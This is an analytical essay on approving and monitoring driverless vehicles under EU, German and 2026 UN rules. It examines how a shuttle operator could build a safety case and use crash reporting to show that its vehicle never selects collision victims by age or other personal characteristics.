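The EU scheme that exempts driverless vehicles from some of the ordinary vehicle rules allowed a manufacturer to register at most 1,500 vehicles of a type per year. In March 2026 the European Commission began to lift this limit, starting with automated valet parking. For parking, it also states explicitly that the approval authority sets the pass and fail criteria for the tests. Cars in this mode may drive no faster than 30 km/h and must avoid every collision with people in their path, so the first driverless function freed from the limit is one of the least likely to face a forced choice.

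### Permits in Germany

Germany splits approval between federal and state authorities. Under the AFGBV, the ordinance on approving and operating autonomous vehicles that took effect in July 2022, the Federal Motor Transport Authority grants an operating permit for the vehicle. A state authority then approves the area where it will drive. The owner can register the vehicle only after both approvals.

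The federal authority receives the declaration on the weighting ban, but the state authority is better placed to know who uses the streets. If the shuttle's route passes a care home and a school, the state authority could ask whether the company's tests included small children and people with walking frames, or simulated only healthy adults.

In November 2022 the Federal Motor Transport Authority approved the first driverless system, a parking service by Bosch and Mercedes-Benz for one garage at Stuttgart airport, where cars park themselves with nobody inside. Volkswagen's self-driving vans in Hamburg began under testing permits, which let a company develop a vehicle under close supervision. A testing permit does not show that an authority has accepted that a finished vehicle complies with the ban.

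### The UN rules of 2026

The UN's forum for vehicle regulations approved two sets of international rules for ADSs in June 2026. UN Regulation No. 185 is for countries that grant type approvals and recognise one another's approvals under a 1958 agreement. It covers cars, buses, lorries and some light four-wheeled vehicles, a much wider scope than the three uses in the EU regulation. Global Technical Regulation No. 26 falls under a 1998 agreement that also includes countries without type approval, such as the United States.

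Regulation No. 185 is not in force yet. The United Nations (2026) sent the draft to the parties on 30 July 2026. It takes effect unless more than a fifth of them object within six months, so the earliest possible date is the end of January 2027. The global regulation needs a further step in each country. According to the *Proposal for a New United Nations Global Technical Regulation* (2026) from NHTSA, the American road safety agency, signatories should start a process to adopt all or part of it into national law, and must give written reasons if they find that they can't.

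According to UN News (2026), the rules will require manufacturers to run an audited safety management system throughout the ADS's life, prove that their simulations are credible, show that the ADS poses no unreasonable risk, and keep monitoring and reporting its performance. GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026) adds that the global regulation requires virtual, track and road tests and a comprehensive safety case. Japan's co-chair of the drafting group told the forum that the rules rely more on these elements than on strict test methods with pass/fail criteria, according to the minutes in GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026).

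GlobalAutoRegs mentions no rule on personal characteristics in its summaries of the two regulations or in its summary of the guidance document of 13 November 2026, which covers subjects from definitions to monitoring after deployment. A summary can omit a single clause, so such a rule may still exist. But the guidance could not create one, because it explains the requirements "without introducing new obligations", as GlobalAutoRegs notes of an earlier draft.

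The question of who counts came up in another form in May 2026, when the organisation Sentient Futures proposed including animals in the definition of other road users. According to the minutes reproduced in GlobalAutoRegs' *Information on the amendments introduced in the draft* (2026), some experts wondered whether an ADS would then have to respond to insects. The experts agreed to discuss the proposal again in July.

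The European Commission already wants to align its own regulation with the UN's. If it accepted approvals under UN Regulation No. 185 in place of approvals under its own regulation, it would have to add the weighting ban as a condition, or manufacturers could avoid the ban by seeking UN approval. Mutual recognition adds to the problem, because a country that accepts a list of inputs could approve a car for use in a country that would have required paired tests.

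The UN's experts have also only begun to consider learned policies. In October 2026 Japan presented an approach to end-to-end systems that involves listing the issues first, then deciding whether such systems need their own requirements, and only then considering amendments. According to GlobalAutoRegs, Japan's concerns include the limited insight into how the network decides, the difficulty of reproducing its behaviour, and the search for causes after an accident. An authority testing for non-interference would face both of the first two problems, because it needs two comparable runs of a network it cannot interpret.

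According to GlobalAutoRegs, China's representative said in January 2026 that the country had written a national regulation based on the draft global one, with additional and more detailed provisions. Britain has chosen a general standard in its Automated Vehicles Act of 2024, under which the government must aim for self-driving vehicles to be at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers. An official can apply that standard to a fleet's accident record, but would need a separate standard to compare how the fleet treats different pedestrians.

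### A safety case for the ban

Since nobody prescribes the evidence, the shuttle company has to construct its own safety case. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. It breaks that claim into smaller ones until a test, a proof or a document can support each one.

Assume that the shuttle has a rule layer beside its network. Whenever the layer cannot confirm that the shuttle will spare everyone, it takes over and brakes in the lane. The company's main claim is that, within the ODD, the shuttle's choice of manoeuvre never depends on anyone's personal characteristics when it cannot avoid endangering one life or another. That claim needs six others:

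| Sub-claim | Evidence | Strength |
|---|---|---|
| 1. The company has correctly separated personal characteristics from facts about the scene | A written list, with the authority's agreement | Weak until authorities publish a list |
| 2. The rule layer takes over in every forced choice | Proof of the trigger's logic, simulated emergencies | Fairly strong |
| 3. The layer's response ignores personal characteristics | Inspection of its code | Strong |
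| 4. The layer receives equally good information about everyone | Detection audits by group, track tests with different dummies | Weak |
| 5. The network does not settle the choice before the layer takes over | Paired tests of speed and position in the preceding seconds | Weak |
| 6. All this is true of every software version on the road | Repeated tests for each release, version records | Moderate |

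The third sub-claim is the easiest to support, since braking in the lane requires no information about people's age. The fourth is much harder, because if perception misses a child, the layer may register the road as clear and leave the network in control. For wheelchair users, the company would probably have to collect its own images before it could measure this risk.

The fifth sub-claim is easy to overlook because inspecting the layer would not reveal a violation. A network that lets the shuttle drift towards old people in ordinary traffic can determine who gets hit before the layer brakes. The ban probably doesn't cover the shuttle's position at that stage, so this sub-claim depends on how the authority interprets the ban as well as on the tests.

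A rough calculation shows where an authority should spend its time. If *dᵢ* is the probability that sub-claim *i* is false, the probability that all six are true is at least

$$1 - \sum_{i=1}^{6} d_i$$

whether or not the errors are connected. Take doubts of 5, 3, 1, 15, 10 and 3 percent, in the order of the table. These figures are invented. They add up to 37 percent, so the authority can be only 63 percent sure that the argument holds. Removing every doubt about the layer's trigger and code would raise that figure by 4 points. Halving the doubt about perception would raise it by 7.5. Officials who concentrated on the code because they can read it would gain the least.

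A manufacturer without a rule layer has a harder task because it has to replace the second, third and fifth sub-claims with paired tests of the network itself, and these tests cannot rule out a breach in an untested scene. An authority could accept such evidence if it had set a tolerance for breaches, but the wording of the ban contains no such tolerance.

### What the crash data leave out

Reports on vehicles in use could in principle make up for gaps in the tests. The European Commission requires the manufacturer to notify authorities of serious collisions without delay, to report within a month any safety problem that needs a remedy, and to submit a yearly summary demonstrating that the ADS meets the performance requirements. Formally, then, the shuttle company has to account for its compliance with the weighting ban every year.

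The data that an automated driving system (ADS) must record does not describe the people outside the vehicle. The ADS logs events such as a collision or the start of an emergency manoeuvre, with the reason where appropriate, the date, time and position, and the software version. The German Road Traffic Act has its own list, which includes speed, acceleration, weather and the state of the software, but it also leaves out the people the vehicle meets.

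The reporting forms that Ciuffo and colleagues propose are more detailed. They cover the type of road user, the severity of injuries, the lighting, the speed before the event and an analysis of its causes, but not the victim's age, gender or disability. A wheelchair user would probably fall under "other", alongside people with very different means of transport. The yearly form has a separate row for collisions with animals but not for collisions with children.

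An investigator could find some of this information elsewhere. The form for single events has a free description, and the manufacturer can state whether video and a police report exist. But the yearly figures are totals, so nobody can recover the victims' ages from them. Ciuffo and colleagues also want to make sure that "no personal details are ever recorded in the databases". That protects victims' privacy, but an official who follows it too strictly can't find out whether the vehicles treat people unequally. Recording an age band such as "65 or over" and a code for mobility aids, without names, would be enough for a comparison.

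Better forms would help most with unequal detection but would hardly ever reveal a breach of the ban. The 1,500 shuttles, driving at an average of 20 km/h, would cover about 110 million kilometres a year. At the rate assumed earlier, one forced choice per 100 million kilometres, they would face roughly one such choice a year. Suppose every case involved one older and one younger person in otherwise equal positions, and the shuttles hit the older one three times out of four. Investigators would need about 29 cases for an 80 percent probability of distinguishing this from chance. That would take the fleet more than 25 years, and in reality the two people's positions would almost never be equal.

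Rerunning a single crash with a victim of a different age would be far more informative, but investigators would need the recorded inputs and the exact software. The EU rules guarantee that the log identifies the software version, but the required ADS data do not include the camera images or the object list.

GlobalAutoRegs reports that in November 2026 the Netherlands proposed terms of reference for a UN group that would draft requirements for crash recorders in automated vehicles and consider additional data, which creates an opportunity to change this. If the recorder stored the planner's inputs for the last few seconds, an investigator could at least test the planner. If it also stored the images, the investigator could test the whole system, but this would require strict rules on who may look at them.

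Near misses could provide an earlier warning, since they are more common than crashes. In October 2026, the European Commission presented research to the UN's experts on a dataset of 1,402 crashes and 5,262 near-crashes. According to GlobalAutoRegs, two simple measures, distance to the vehicle ahead and time to collision, scored 0.883 and 0.832 respectively at telling crashes from normal driving, on a scale where 0.5 is guesswork and 1 is perfect. If manufacturers calculated similar measures separately for older and younger pedestrians, data from ordinary traffic would show whether a car passed older people more closely, long before the first forced choice. Such a difference would be a reason to run paired tests, but it would not prove a breach.

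### Approval as a continued experiment

In *A Laboratory on the Road*, Eriksson criticises this kind of approval as the continuation of an experiment. If some of a system's behaviour emerges only on the open road, no file can contain all the relevant evidence, and an authority that lets the shuttle onto the road is also starting another round of tests, in which pedestrians take part without having asked to.

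Regulators would agree with some of this. Ciuffo and colleagues write that the safety of these vehicles needs to be evaluated once enough of them have driven in a sufficient range of traffic and conditions, and that reports from the road should help authorities check both the original safety case and the rules themselves. They want manufacturers to learn from one another's critical situations, and they say reporting is meant to improve safety, not assign blame. An authority that waited for complete evidence would never approve anything, because some of that evidence comes only from use, and human drivers would continue to kill people in the meantime.

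For ordinary safety, this is a reasonable defence. Collisions leave evidence, manufacturers must report the serious ones, and an authority can restrict or withdraw an approval if there are too many. The limit of 1,500 vehicles a year also keeps the experiment small while officials learn.

The defence does not apply to the weighting ban. A shuttle that selected its victims by age could drive for decades without its accident record standing out, and the required data would not explain the accidents it did have. An authority that wants to learn about equal treatment from vehicles in use must require the manufacturer, as a condition of approval, to keep the inputs from every serious collision and rerun the event with a different person in the victim's place.
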